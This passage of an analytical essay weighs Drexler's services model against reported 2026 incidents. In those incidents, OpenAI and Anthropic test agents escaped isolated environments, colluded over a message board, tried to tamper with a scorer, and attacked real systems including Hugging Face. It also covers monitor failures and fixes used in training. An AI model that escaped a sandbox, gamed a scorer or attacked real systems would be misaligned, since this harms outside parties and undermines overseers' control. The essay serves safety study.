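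Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness couldn't be exploited. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a general way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They could probably have passed by submitting these flags, but they believed the scorer would also read a record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

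The agents therefore started large joint projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and one of these led to the break-in. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Thaman's results had suggested that a hidden evaluator might make exploits more attractive, and here agents that couldn't see the evaluator put great effort into investigating it.

The agents had separate tasks and separate scores, so Drexler is right that they did not begin as a single maximizer. But their impossible tasks gave them a common interest. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents had produced something like the directing service that Ngo worried about, though nobody had built one.

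Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each system does only what its own score rewards. By pooling their results, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Drexler had warned that agent-like behavior might emerge from connected services, and his conditions for preventing collusion were largely absent when agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on just two models, so there was little diversity among them. The message board also gave them a shared memory that outlasted any one agent's task.

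### Anthropic's simulated targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access. However, the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, and neither company knew it was open.

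| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a flag | Break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag |
| Actions the designers believed were available | Running commands and installing packages on an isolated computer | Attacking machines inside a simulation |
| Actions also available in fact | Messaging other agents, and reaching the internet through an unknown flaw | Reaching the internet through an open connection |

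Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped when it realized that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

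Each model worked alone and pursued only the flag. The runs were bounded, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but that was long enough for Mythos 5 to try several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. This makes Yudkowsky's example of a tic-tac-toe player that gets online and pays a bystander look less fanciful.

Anthropic first attributed these mainly to operational failures, because a model told it is in a simulation might reasonably treat real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task even when this could do harm.

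To test this, Anthropic reran the models from partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Specifying which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented its attack, but none of the original instructions did so.

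### Missing limits and failed limits

Supporters of the services view can reply that these systems were nothing like Drexler's services. They were general agents with command lines, and their developers had told them to attack something. A translator that can only return a page of text could not have broken into anything. Drexler wants a limit on scope of action, but Anthropic's instructions didn't say where the model could look for the flag. On this account, the incidents are not evidence that such limits fail, because the limits were missing.

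This reply works well for Anthropic's four incidents, which the company believes would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The incidents also seem to have been rare. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, but it covered so many kinds of work that it gives little idea of how often a model would misuse an open connection during an impossible task.

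Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. This case is harder to explain as a missing limit that nobody had noticed, because the testers knew what the model could reach.

The reply fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had limits and they failed. Earlier agents had taken control of the package service, and their activity made it crash on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew a shared login from new work, blocked the weak points it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and had reached the internet again. Yudkowsky's idea of the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this pattern. In Thaman's benchmark, models often returned to honest work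 when a shortcut disappeared, but many of OpenAI's agents had no honest solution available.

Drexler's rule about boundaries still holds in this case, in a sense. The agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so a chain connected the agents to the internet. But OpenAI could have applied the rule only if it had known about that chain, part of which depended on an undiscovered flaw. It lacked a complete list of actions and their effects, which is the first condition for a well-characterized domain.

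Evidence for his proposal to watch which services a system uses is mixed. Anthropic tested a monitor on the record of Mythos 5's attack, and the monitor was much more effective when it couldn't read the model's written reasoning. It flagged about half of the model's actions, compared with only about 1 percent when it had the reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated. At OpenAI, however, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board, and decided that the test could continue.

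Offensive tasks also only partly explain the trouble, since some of it involved agents that nobody had told to attack anything. In May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to get internet access through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed an unavailable protein file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

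Anthropic found similar behavior in simulations of ordinary programming and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its isolated environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated system designed these situations to provoke bad behavior, so the rates in normal use are probably lower.

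Training may explain part of OpenAI's case as well. The company had trained its internal research model while the earlier message board and internet route were open, so the model may have learned to look for them. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack that included a message board. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit scoring flaws did so in 38 percent of runs.

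The rest of the reply is correct that these were general agents with broad access to a computer, but the access had a purpose. OpenAI explains that some of its work required browsing or software packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness. This is a small version of Ngo's dilemma. Without the package service, the agents would have been easier to isolate, but they could have done less. The reply is much stronger for translation than for programming or research, where a useful service often needs to run commands and install software.

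Drexler's penalties might have helped with the impossible tasks. Suppose success earns 1 point, stopping earns 0, and a plan that succeeds with probability *p* loses *c* points for its effort and side effects. The plan is worth *p* − *c*, so stopping is better whenever *c* is greater than *p*. Without a penalty, any plan with some chance of success beats stopping. A penalty of 0.5 would rule out a break-in with a 10 percent chance of success, but an honest plan with a 95 percent chance would still be worth trying.

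A system that has to estimate its own side effects can underestimate them. Suppose a system loses 10 points for a break-in if the target is real and nothing if it is simulated. With a 10 percent chance of success, the system should stop if it estimates more than a 1 percent chance that the target is real. If it concludes that it is in a simulation, it will go ahead however large the penalty is.

Anthropic now trains models on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewards the models only for accepting failure. In one experiment, it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of tasks that teach such boundaries. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of its training, partly because it suspected that they made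 the model lazy, and employees had found the resulting model much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.
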